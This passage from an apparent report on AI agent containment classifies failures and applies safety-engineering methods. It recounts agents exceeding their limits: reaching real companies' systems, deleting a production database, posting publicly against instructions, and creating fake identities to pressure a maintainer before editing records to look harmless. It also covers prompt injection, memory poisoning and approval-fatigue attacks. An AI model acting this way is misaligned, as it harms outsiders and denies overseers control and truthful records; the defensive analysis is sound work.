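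OpenAI's harness comparison bears most directly on containment. OpenAI found that the ChatGPT harness and system prompt could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also reported a preliminary result for Codex, using as the baseline the short, generic prompts with which it evaluates research models. OpenAI gives the ratios without the underlying rates or the number of runs, so readers cannot tell how often a model would still compromise outside systems. A 100-fold drop would leave one case in 500 runs if the original rate was 20 in 100, but one in 10,000 if it was one in 100.

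If the finding holds up, it seriously undermines the idea that a model's test results still apply when the model is used in a different setup. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt, and the tendency changed by a factor of a hundred. A result of this kind applies to the combination of model, harness and prompt. It is still useful to people who use ChatGPT, because OpenAI supplies all three, but it is of little use to the billing company if that company rents the model and writes its own harness.

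Testing a model without the product's safeguards does not always show the worst case, since Opus 4.6's score dropped inside a scaffold. Developers could still defend such a test as a way to look for the worst case, which is a good reason to run one. OpenAI's comparison also does not show how much of the improvement came from the prompt alone. If most of it did, an operator with a flawed containment boundary might see a hundred times fewer breaches without having fixed the flaw.

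Public comparisons like OpenAI's are rare. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which used GPT-4o as one of its test cases, found that most companies reported evaluations either before or after adding safeguards, but not both. With only one set of results, a customer cannot tell how much of the safety comes from the model and how much would be lost in an installation without the same safeguards.

### What security teams already cover

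Companies know how to restrict credentials and isolate machines, and many have outsiders check that they do. In the agent index, only five of 30 agents had no documented compliance with standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security. Eighteen had a programme for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. OpenAI concluded after July that familiar principles, such as giving each program as few permissions as possible and separating networks, are as vital as ever. So the premise has a sound basis, because containment mostly requires methods that security teams already have.

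Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from its environment, from safety, which protects the environment from the system. By that definition, a security team can do well at keeping intruders away from the billing company's agent without ever asking what the agent could do to other systems. Containment requires the team to ask that question and treat the agent as a possible intruder.

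Security teams have some practice at this because they also deal with malicious software and dishonest employees, but their assumptions may be out of date. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by a human attacker's attention. It says its own earlier controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time".

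Like ISO/IEC 42001 certification, other compliance certificates provide little information about a particular agent. HubSpot, which sells tools for building business agents, lists several compliance certifications for its Breeze agents and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system. Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test. They also point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and that the customer cannot inspect the model.

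Test environments need separate attention because evaluators may have switched off some safeguards. Lu points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) that controls designed for customer use may need to be placed differently in these environments. A security team's approval of the production network does not cover the test network.

The skills exist, but somebody has to apply them to the agent, and the security team needs the model's test results to know how strong a boundary to build. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research that matches an agent's capabilities to the risks of the environment where it will run. This requires assessing both the model and the environment, so testing the model doesn't justify skipping the environment.

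### Models that keep to their instructions

If an agent's actions (T) always stay within what the operator has authorised (A), the operator could leave the other actions it can reach (R) unrestricted. OpenAI's harness comparison lends this idea some support, because an agent that rarely goes out of bounds gives the boundary fewer chances to fail. Good training also protects against unauthorised actions that nobody has thought to block.

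Khlaaf objects that a system can do what its designer intended and still be unsafe. AI researchers use "alignment" for the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Engineers treat what people want from a system as a requirement. Safety engineers separately examine how a system could cause harm even while it meets its requirements, then add functions that make the harm rarer or less severe. Khlaaf argues that developers who equate meeting requirements with safety can "abdicate safety" by pointing out that their system does what they intended. The billing company's deleted invoices fit this argument well, since the agent ran exactly the script requested in the ticket.

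One could argue that a truly aligned agent would have checked the database address first, since nobody at the company intended to lose the invoices. Defining intent broadly enough makes the premise true by definition, but then nobody can establish by testing that a model satisfies it. Khlaaf answers that a system with good aims still needs a risk assessment, because its complexity, scale and unknown failure modes can produce harm that nobody intended.

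A further difficulty is that an agent receives instructions from more than one source, so a model's readiness to follow them can be part of the problem. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) explains that agents combine trusted instructions with outside data, and that tampered material in an agent's memory can steer what it does later. Staufer and colleagues cite security researchers who found that Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, could treat text on a malicious web page as commands.

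Instructions can also conflict with the containment boundary. On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI training task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, although the agent had no internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally set a task that the agent could not complete while respecting the network restriction. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to reach outside resources through the package server, but failed. An assessor who gave the same model only solvable tasks might never see it try to get around the restriction.

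An agent that never goes beyond its authorised actions therefore needs no boundary. However, no operator can show that its agent will stay within those actions for every script, web page and badly written task it encounters.

### Why the focus persists

These four premises explain why a careful assessor might start with the model, but not why so many organisations look no further than the model. Researchers have suggested several institutional causes, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

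The best-supported explanation is the habit of comparing models on benchmarks. Rauh and colleagues found that evaluators relied heavily on automated benchmarks, which AI practitioners know and prefer, and that many developers had published their evaluations as part of product announcements. Developers in a hurry also reuse old tests. The GPT-3 and Gopher papers used modified versions of a 2019 sentiment-bias test, and a later toxicity test for Google's PaLM 2 was based on the same test's prompts. According to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), people also use fixed benchmarks to decide on releases, market and buy AI products, and argue about public policy.

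Benchmark scores are easy to compare partly because they leave out the model's surroundings. A score that depended on one company's network would be of little use to another company. But these comparisons are less reliable than they look. When Gringras changed only the format of the questions, from multiple choice to open answers, scores on most of the benchmarks moved by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras therefore warns against basing a release decision on a single combined safety score.

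Confidentiality restricts what outsiders can assess. Rauh and colleagues think evaluators probably neglected filters because companies keep them private, while anyone can query a model through its public interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a similar obstacle to testing how different companies' agents interact. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "the model" that Google DeepMind argued was incapable of scheming included its tools, memory and guardrails. Yet confidentiality does not explain why developers, who have full access to their own infrastructure, also publish so little about it.

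Capability thresholds and laws about models cannot have started the focus on models, because the evaluations that Rauh and colleagues collected stop in 2023 and already show it. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored followed the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the EU Code and California's law came later still. These rules may well reinforce the focus, since a company that has to report on a model's capabilities will pay to test them. California can also fine a developer up to a million dollars for violating the developer's own framework, which may discourage precise promises about sandboxes, though both effects are conjecture.

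Khlaaf blames barriers between professional communities for some of the confusion, arguing that AI researchers borrowed methods from safety and security engineering without the background knowledge needed to apply them. Separate teams inside a company could have the same effect. At OpenAI, one team noticed warning signs in May that the leaders of incident response did not know about in July. But this example concerns one company's response to an incident, so it does not show that separate teams make assessors concentrate on models.

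Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people treat safety as a property of models because it would be "convenient for everyone if it were true". Companies could decide with confidence whether to release a model, researchers could apply the technical methods they know, and it would be fairly clear who should pay for harm. They offer no evidence for this explanation, but they identify an incentive that fits it. A developer can retrain a model that it finds producing dangerous text. If it finds a form of misuse it cannot prevent, however, it must either withhold the model or admit to releasing it anyway, so it may prefer not to look for such misuse. The same reasoning could apply to weaknesses in a customer's network, which the developer cannot repair. It does not apply to a developer's own test environment, where the developer controls both the network and the model and can close an unintended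 route itself.

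## The kinds of containment failure

Different kinds of containment failure need different repairs, although people often call them all "escapes". Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests in May 2026. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes an escape through a loophole that the model discovered, while Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* describes a supposedly isolated test system that had mistakenly remained connected to the internet. Engineers can close a loophole by repairing the existing barrier, but if there was no barrier, they need to install one and check that it works.

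### Six kinds

The six kinds of failure below differ in how the authorised, reachable and taken actions (A, R and T) failed to match, and in which safeguard should have acted.

| Kind | What went wrong | Safeguard that should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Absent boundary** | The operator believes that certain actions lie outside R, but nothing blocks them. | The barrier that the operator thought was there |
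| **Unintended route** | A barrier blocks the direct path, but a permitted service can perform the same action for the agent. | Limits on what the service does at an agent's request |
| **Excess authority** | The agent's credentials or permissions allow actions that its task does not need and its operator did not mean to allow. | Narrower permissions, or a person's approval before a serious action |
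| **Linked runs** | Separate runs exchange information or tools, so together they can reach more than any of them could alone. | Separation between runs, and monitoring across them |
| **Unheeded warning** | T includes an unauthorised action and an alarm reports it, but the system keeps running. | A responder or an automatic stop |
| **Alterable safeguard** | R includes actions that change, disable or mislead a safeguard. | Protection that keeps the safeguard out of the agent's reach |

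If the billing company's documents describe a network rule that no engineer switched on, the boundary is absent. If the rule works but the agent obtains a forbidden web page through the package server, it has found an unintended route. The deleted invoices are a case of excess authority, because the test needed only a practice database but the sandbox held credentials for the live one.

Linked runs are harder to spot. Suppose an agent working on invoices finds a password for the payroll system but has no connection to that system, while an agent working on payroll reports has the connection but no password. If both can write to the same folder, together they can open the payroll system. A reviewer who examines each run separately will miss this, because neither run can do it alone.

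When a safeguard is alterable, R can grow while the agent is working. If the coding agent can edit the file that lists approved internet domains, a reviewer who reads that file in the morning knows only what the agent could reach at that time.

Excess authority covers only what the operator never meant to allow. If the company's managers knowingly allow the agent to delete old invoices and later regret it, they have made a bad decision, but containment has not failed.

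The list leaves out two simpler failures: an agent breaks through a barrier because of a flaw in the barrier's software, or a monitor detects nothing. Both are failures of a single safeguard and can accompany any of the six kinds. An unheeded warning always accompanies another failure, since the agent must already have been able to take the action that set off the alarm.

### Microsoft's list of attacks on agents

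Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a list of failure modes for agents in April 2025. It followed a 2019 list for traditional AI systems, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). According to Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, the team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow.

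That first edition was largely a forecast. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the second edition, which draws on a year of attacks on deployed agents and adds seven failure modes.

| Microsoft's addition | What happens | Closest of the six kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plugin or tool description from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour. | Unintended route |
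| Goal hijacking | Hostile instructions that resemble part of the task redirect the agent's goal. | None |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and a coordinating agent believes it. | Excess authority |
| Visual attack | An image or screen contains instructions that a person would not notice. | None |
| Session contamination | Data that an attacker plants early in a session biases the agent's later steps. | None, unless the data carries over into other runs |
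| Protocol and plugin abuse | A malicious tool server overrides the behaviour of trusted ones. | Unintended route |
| Disclosure of architecture | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for human approval. | None, though attackers use the information to exploit other weaknesses |

Four of the seven have no clear counterpart because they explain why an agent's behaviour changes. Goal hijacking moves T, whereas the six kinds explain why the rest of the system fails to stop the new behaviour. An operator needs both explanations, because even if a hijacked agent can reach very little and the damage is small, the operator still wants to know how the attacker got in.

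The older entries include memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in an agent's stored memory. Microsoft reports that one successful attack is enough, because the agent then carries the instructions into later sessions. This is a form of linked runs in which the same agent performs each run.

Microsoft's evidence also suggests that permitted services are a major source of weakness. In 2025, researchers and vendors published 99 vulnerabilities in software related to the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools. An audit of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, found 512 vulnerabilities. The framework's marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some designed to steal credentials. An operator who approves such a plugin may see only one new function, but the agent also gains whatever else the plugin can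 do.

None of the seven additions covers a boundary that nobody installed. All seven involve or help an adversary, but no outsider attacked Gemini in May. A company that checked only for these additions would prepare for hostile web pages but might never test whether its network is isolated.

### A taxonomy of sandboxes

Singh and colleagues classify sandboxes rather than attacks, into five overlapping types: simulations, digital twins (virtual copies linked to a real machine or plant), security ranges where testers stage attacks, trials supervised by a regulator, and environments where software agents use tools. Each type has a typical weakness. Agent environments, for instance, often leave out the legal, privacy and security consequences that the same tools would have in real use.

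Combining types can fill a gap in the evidence, but it also creates new connections. A link that lets engineers observe a plant through its digital twin may also carry commands back to the plant. In this report, that counts as an unintended route through a service approved for observation.

Singh and colleagues then describe ten classes of threat, which lead to two broad failure modes. In a containment breach, harm gets out of the sandbox. In evidentiary corruption, somebody or something changes the experiment or its records so that the system appears safer than it is. The six kinds all concern breaches. A classification of containment failures would not cover an experiment that contained every action but whose log was edited.

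A claim is only as strong as its weakest piece of evidence, so altered records create false assurance only if they raise the lowest grade. Suppose the billing company's claim that its sandbox is secure needs evidence on network isolation (weak), permissions (moderate) and logging (strong). The overall grade is weak. If an agent alters the records so that the evidence on permissions looks strong, the overall grade stays weak. If it hides the gap in the network so that the evidence on isolation looks strong, the overall grade rises to moderate, and the company trusts the sandbox more than it should.

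Each threat in this scheme begins with an actor who has a goal, some knowledge and some ability. That suits a thief or a dishonest employee, but it is a poor fit when the problem is a missing boundary. The nearest class for Gemini is a "misaligned or malicious" system under test, although Google says the model mistook the real websites for part of the exercise. An analyst who must choose an actor first may spend time on the model's motives while the network stays open.

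Neither taxonomy reports how often each failure occurs. Singh and colleagues built theirs from published literature and say that their ranking of problems has no empirical basis. Microsoft describes some failures as very frequent in its tests but gives no counts.

### Gemini and the missing boundary

Irregular, an independent firm that tests models' cyber skills for several developers, ran the Gemini evaluation. According to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), the model got into one organisation's system by guessing passwords and into two others by using credentials from a public repository. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that the same issue had affected other AI laboratories.

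Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains the issue without naming Google. The firm had simulated a medium-sized company and asked models to help a malicious employee obtain sensitive data. Its engineers chose a fictional company name that, through an oversight, matched a real internet domain. The instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, and models kept to those addresses in the vast majority of runs. In a handful of runs, they targeted the real domain.

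Gulf News reports that the test system should have had no internet connection. If so, the failure was an absent boundary. A barrier that matched this description would have stopped all these actions, and the model did not have to bypass anything. Engadget describes a loophole, which would instead suggest an unintended route. Irregular writes that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. Its staff may have enabled access for one purpose and left it wider than the task required, in which case the failure would be excess authority.

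Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers, to prevent "future misunderstandings". This suggests that testers and developers may have understood the boundary differently. One organisation can assume there is a barrier that the other knows it never installed, and neither will notice the mismatch until they compare their assumptions.

A missing boundary is easy to overlook because agents may rarely attempt anything it would have blocked. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found three after reviewing 141,006 runs of its own models. Even at a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a reader of the logs from 1,000 independent runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no incidents (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A long record of uneventful runs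 is therefore poor evidence that a barrier exists. Testing the barrier directly before each run would be much quicker and more reliable.

Monitoring did not make up for the missing barrier. Irregular notes that logs from cyber tests are full of attacks the models are supposed to carry out, so ordinary monitoring tools flag both legitimate and illegitimate actions. The Gemini incidents took place in May, and Irregular told Google about them in late July.

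"In all three of these instances, the model stopped," Google's security vice-president Heather Adkins told AFP (*Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords*, 2026). Google did not consider this misalignment, and compared the episode with a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them. Stopping counts in the model's favour, but by then it had already entered the systems. Unlike companies that run bug bounties, the three companies affected had not invited anyone to look for weaknesses.

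A model needs little skill to get past a boundary that is missing. Irregular says that the real domain was easy for most frontier models to enter, and concludes that the incident shows nothing notable about any one of them. That may be true of entering the domain, but not of everything that models did once they had a connection. The Record contrasts a spokesperson's denial of "a sophisticated cyber action" with Anthropic's description of an agent going to "extensive lengths" in one of the related incidents.

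The same outcome can result from different kinds of containment failure. In an experiment by Trajectory Labs in October 2026, agents reached the live website of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. This would be an absent boundary if the experimenters thought the agents were offline, an unintended route if the agents went through an approved service, and excess authority if they had open internet access for a task that needed only limited access. It would not be a containment failure if the experimenters had meant the agents to visit the site.

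### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) knew that its agents were connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, in which agents were supposed to attack simulated networks. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

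In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project, researched its maintainers, and created fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the change. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

AISI insists that no model escaped. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI also gave the agents no instructions to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because these had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. One could therefore say that the agents used access they had been given in a badly designed test, and that this was not a containment failure.

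That view confuses R with A. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools for the task. Writing to strangers under invented names is a different activity, and AISI itself places the 19 actions outside the test's scope. Operators leave much of the authorised set unwritten, so it has to include limits that any competent employee would recognise.

An operator could misuse this reasoning by declaring any embarrassing action unauthorised after the event. That is a weak objection to classing the fake identities and malicious code as unauthorised, but it may be a stronger one for the least serious of the 19 actions. An operator that wants to avoid such arguments should write down the purpose of each permission before the run.

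The other half of the definition is whether anyone stopped the actions in time. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days, and the agent's messages had reached people outside. The maintainer who rejected the code had no connection to the test, and AISI had no right to rely on that person's vigilance.

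The incident was therefore a containment failure, even though the sandbox held. The attempt on the open-source project was also a near miss for a much worse failure, because only a person's judgement kept the malicious code from reaching the project's users.

Excess authority describes the failure best, because newer agents could do more with the same open access than earlier models could. AISI admits that it had judged this access an acceptable risk for the earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber tests.

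The incident is also an example of linked runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, that invited other agents on the same challenge to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. AISI did not control the site, so stopping the runs could not remove the messages, accounts and files, and AISI had to ask GitHub for help. Narrower internet access would have dealt with both problems.

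Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent). These figures are a poor guide to how often each model misbehaves, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later runs built on what that agent had left behind. AISI also found that a faulty prompt had led agents in several runs to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, although agents with correct instructions sometimes took unsanctioned actions too.

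### Excess authority in ordinary use

In July 2025 Replit's AI coding agent deleted the production database of a customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones. Unlike Lemkin's instruction, this separation narrows R.

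Amazon had an outage in December 2025 that involved its coding agent, Kiro, and blamed the access settings instead of the AI. The company may be right about the model, but an agent clearly has excess authority when its settings let it interrupt a live service and nobody intended to give it that power. The access settings are part of the deployed system too, so Amazon's explanation only moves the fault from one part of that system to another. The outage would be an ordinary operating mistake, rather than a containment failure, only if someone entitled to approve the change had knowingly approved it.

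OpenAI had a similar problem with an internal model that posted to public GitHub against its instructions. AISI's agents had no rule about their conduct on the site, but this model had one and broke it, so clearer instructions alone would not have been enough. If the task never required public posting, an account without permission to publish would have prevented the post. If the model had no account with that permission and posted through an approved tool, the case also belongs under unintended routes, and changing the account's permissions would not stop the model from posting through the tool.

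Good performance in a test environment does not show that an agent's authority is narrow enough. Singh and colleagues ask whether completing most tasks on WebArena and ToolSandbox, which supply imitation websites and tools, supports a claim that an agent would be safe with real accounts. Their method gives the claim the lowest possible grade, "absent", however many tasks the agent completes, because the tests don't show that permission checks would limit what it does with those accounts.

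### Warnings and safeguards that an agent can influence

AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of their alert. OpenAI's staff also had an alert in June 2026 but let the evaluation continue, so that part of the Hugging Face incident was an unheeded warning. These alerts arrive after an agent has acted. Many companies also rely on approval requests, which a person receives before the agent acts.

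Microsoft's testers exploited weaknesses in approval requests more consistently than any other failure mode. Sometimes they produced so many requests that people approved them without looking, or divided a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed a review. They also exploited systems that ask for approval only some of the time. In several tests, an outside message led to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human action beyond starting the agent.

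These attacks show that an approval step can fail in ways that need different repairs, but they were deliberate attacks by specialists, so they do not show how often an agent would get round an approver on its own. If a tired employee clicks "yes" without reading, the warning has gone unheeded, and the company should send fewer requests and reserve them for actions that are hard to reverse. If the employee reads carefully but the agent has written a misleading description of its own action, the safeguard is alterable. Microsoft recommends generating the description from the commands the agent is about to run, and showing the request whenever a rule requires it, regardless of the model's output.

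An agent at AISI tried something similar on an outsider. When somebody publicly challenged its proposed code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The agent could change part of the record the maintainer relied on, though not the maintainer's standards.

OpenAI's package server is an example of several kinds of failure. Raftari points out that it supplied packages, served as shared memory for agents, and was a target for agents seeking higher privileges. It was therefore an unintended route, a link between runs, and a safeguard that agents could alter. Limiting the requests it accepts would close the route but not protect its administrator account, and protecting that account would not stop agents from leaving each other messages.

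To keep a safeguard out of an agent's reach, engineers have to check what the two share. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot whose software stop command waits in the same queue as its ordinary commands, so it never arrives if the queue is blocked. They recommend an emergency stop that cuts the power independently of the robot's controller. The billing company could likewise store the agent's logs, and the switch that ends its run, on a machine for which the agent has no credentials.

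## Analysing safeguards one by one: failure modes, fault trees and shared causes

An engineer at the billing company could examine the coding agent's safeguards one at a time with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the method behind Microsoft's list of attacks on agents. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes FMEA as bottom-up because the analyst starts with the failure of a single component and predicts its effects. Other methods start with an accident and work back to its causes. Most of these methods come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and safety researchers disagree about how well they suit AI.

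### Failure mode and effects analysis

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) divides the work into six steps. The team first lists what each part of the system is supposed to do, then the ways each part could fail to do it. Next, it looks for the causes of these failures and describes their effects on the part itself and on the whole system. In the fifth step it scores each failure mode, and in the sixth it proposes repairs.

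The wording used in the first step can determine which failures the team finds. If the team writes that the package server "supplies software libraries", a server that also fetches web pages has not failed, because it still supplies libraries. Adding "and nothing else" makes fetching a web page a failure mode with its own row in the table.

| Safeguard and its function | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
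|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network rule:** blocks every outside connection from the sandbox | The rule is missing from a new sandbox. | An engineer built the sandbox from an old template. | The agent can connect to any website. | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| **Package server:** supplies libraries and nothing else | The server fetches any web page on request. | Nobody changed the default setting. | The agent can reach the internet through an approved service. | 8 | 5 | 8 | 320 |
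| **Monitor:** raises an alarm when the agent contacts an unapproved address | The monitor receives no data but reports that all is well. | The log storage is full. | Nobody notices a breach in time. | 7 | 4 | 7 | 196 |

The last column is the risk priority number, which the team gets by multiplying three ranks from 1 to 10: severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection rank means the failure would probably stay hidden. The ranks in this table are invented.

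Multiplying ranks can put the repairs in the wrong order. Suppose the team adds two more failure modes. The sandbox may hold credentials for the live database, which the team considers very serious but unlikely and fairly easy to spot (10 × 2 × 3 = 60). The monitor's daily summary may list some blocked requests twice, which is trivial but common (2 × 9 × 5 = 90). If the team worked down the list by score, it would fix the summary before protecting the customers' invoices.

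The underlying problem is that ranks show only an order. In radiotherapy, where hospitals also use FMEA, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) notes that the scales for occurrence and detection are "highly non-linear", but keeps the multiplication for consistency and convenience. If each step up the occurrence scale meant that a failure happened ten times as often, moving from rank 2 to rank 4 would double the risk priority number, but the failure would be a hundred times as frequent. The billing company would do better to review every row with a high severity, whatever its risk priority number.

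Occurrence is especially hard to rank for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a model whose training rewarded it for deceiving its reviewers. Severity is catastrophic, detection is very unlikely, and occurrence is "low but non-zero". With severity and detection both at 10, an occurrence rank of 1 gives a score of 100 and a rank of 3 gives 300, so a guess about occurrence can triple the score. Language models can draft such tables quickly, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that they assign the three scores inconsistently and that a person has to check them. The billing company would also have to revise its occurrence ranks whenever it switched to a more skilled model.

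*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) applied part of FMEA to an agent that was already running, an unfinished AI system for auditing company accounts. The researchers prepared 120 sets of synthetic documents, 100 of which also came in a version with one planted error, and ran the system 220 times. Monitors produced 10,453 findings. The researchers sorted these by severity and sent 243 to people, a 43-fold reduction.

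A quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden files as missing documents, caused 220 of the 243 findings. Every finding received the severity that the researchers had assigned to its monitor beforehand, so the experiment could not test whether the ranking was right. They left out probability and exposure, the other two parts of their risk score, because a synthetic test gave them no basis for estimating either. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI.

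The monitors could not tell the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. The system treated every document as an invoice, and this fault hid the effects of the planted errors. At the billing company, a monitor that reports a thousand harmless package requests a day could hide a harmful one in the same way.

### Fault trees, event trees, bow-ties and HAZOP

A fault tree begins with one unwanted outcome, called the top event. As *JFTA-Bench* (2026) describes, the analyst breaks it down into simpler failures and connects them with logic gates. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must occur to cause the event above it, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

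Suppose the top event is that the agent reaches an outside website and nobody notices in time. A direct connection requires both the network rule in the sandbox and the firewall at the edge of the company's network to fail, so an AND gate joins these two failures. The agent could also go through the package server, so an OR gate joins that route to the direct one. On either route, the monitor must also miss the breach.

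Engineers then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. There are two in this tree:

- the network rule fails, the firewall fails and the monitor misses the breach;
- the package server fetches web pages and the monitor misses the breach.

The team has learned, without using any numbers, that only the monitor protects the company if the package server is open. Real trees are harder to read by eye. The 126 trees in *JFTA-Bench* have 140 nodes on average. Cut sets can also help after an accident. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how to get from a list of possible failures to an explanation of one that happened.

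Researchers have started to apply the idea to AI agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the smallest sets of conditions that a defender must remove to block every modelled route to large-scale damage. It finds that one reliable authorisation check outside the agent would block all of these routes. The proof is about a model of an attack and cannot show that a particular check is reliable.

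An event tree runs forward from an initial failure. If the network rule stops working, the first branch depends on whether the firewall blocks the connection, the second on whether the monitor raises an alarm, and the last on whether the responder ends the run. The tree shows the order of events, which a fault tree usually leaves out. The team can write a time beside each branch to see whether the responder would act before a secret leaves the company.

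A bow-tie diagram combines the two directions. The unwanted event goes in the middle, with causes and preventive safeguards on the left, and consequences and measures that limit the damage on the right. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, use the example of a model that copies itself. Access to extra hardware is a possible cause, and access barriers are a preventive safeguard. The copying might also go unnoticed, so they suggest detecting copies automatically. More detailed versions add the conditions that could weaken a safeguard, such as an approver having too many requests to read.

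Bow-ties are quick to draw, and they make it easy to spot a cause with no safeguard between it and the central event. But they ignore interactions between causes, and Koessler and Schuett warn that drawing one often only records what people already know. That record can still be valuable when the knowledge is scattered across teams. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) uses bow-ties for this purpose in interviews with developers of AI agents. Each developer picks a risk they have tried to reduce, then names its causes, the safeguards they have applied, and any difficulties in applying them.

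A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps a team think of failures that nobody has listed yet. The team combines each step of a process with guide words such as "more", "reverse" and "other than". For the step "the agent requests a library from the package server", these guide words suggest three failures, all of which happened at OpenAI. "Other than" suggests a request for something that is not a library, "more" suggests so many requests that the server breaks down, and "reverse" suggests that the agent uploads something to the server, where another agent could read it.

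### A worked example with invented figures

The team can estimate how much protection the two barriers provide if it allows for shared causes of failure. Suppose the agent attempts one forbidden direct connection in every run. The network rule and the firewall each fail in 1 per cent of runs, and the monitor misses 10 per cent of breaches. If all these failures are independent, the probability of an uncaught breach is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per run, or an average of one in every 100,000 runs.

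Now suppose that both barriers get their settings from the same list of addresses, so a mistake in the list opens both, and that such mistakes account for 10 per cent of each barrier's failures. The probability that a mistake in the list opens both barriers is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each barrier also fails independently with probability 0.009, so the probability that both do so in the same run is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, almost eleven times the figure for independent failures. The monitor still misses 10 per cent of breaches, so the company should expect about 11 uncaught breaches in 100,000 runs.

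Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The share of failures it accounts for, here 10 per cent, is called the beta factor. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety systems at the Large Hadron Collider, notes that even a fairly small shared cause can dominate the result when the barriers are otherwise reliable. In this example, the shared cause produces more than 90 per cent of the double failures.

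| Invented case | Probability that all the barriers fail | Uncaught breaches expected in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two barriers, independent failures | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 1 |
| Two barriers, 10 per cent of failures shared | 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081 | about 11 |
| A third barrier that uses the same list | 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001001 | about 10 |
| Two barriers, and the shared cause also blinds the monitor | 0.001081 | about 101 |

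A third barrier would make breaches a hundred times rarer if it failed independently, but here it prevents less than one breach per 100,000 runs. Giving the firewall its own list would prevent about ten breaches per 100,000 runs. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For the billing company, that means separate settings, separate administrator accounts and separate storage for the monitor's logs.

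None of these cases includes the package server. If the server fetches web pages on request, it does so in every run, so an agent that tries that route once per run will succeed and go unnoticed in 10 per cent of runs, or 10,000 times in 100,000. A team that analyses only the direct route, however carefully, will underestimate the number of uncaught breaches by a factor of about a thousand.

### How often AI safeguards fail together

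A beta factor of 10 per cent may be far too low when the safeguards are themselves AI models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", though one researcher has tried to measure it.

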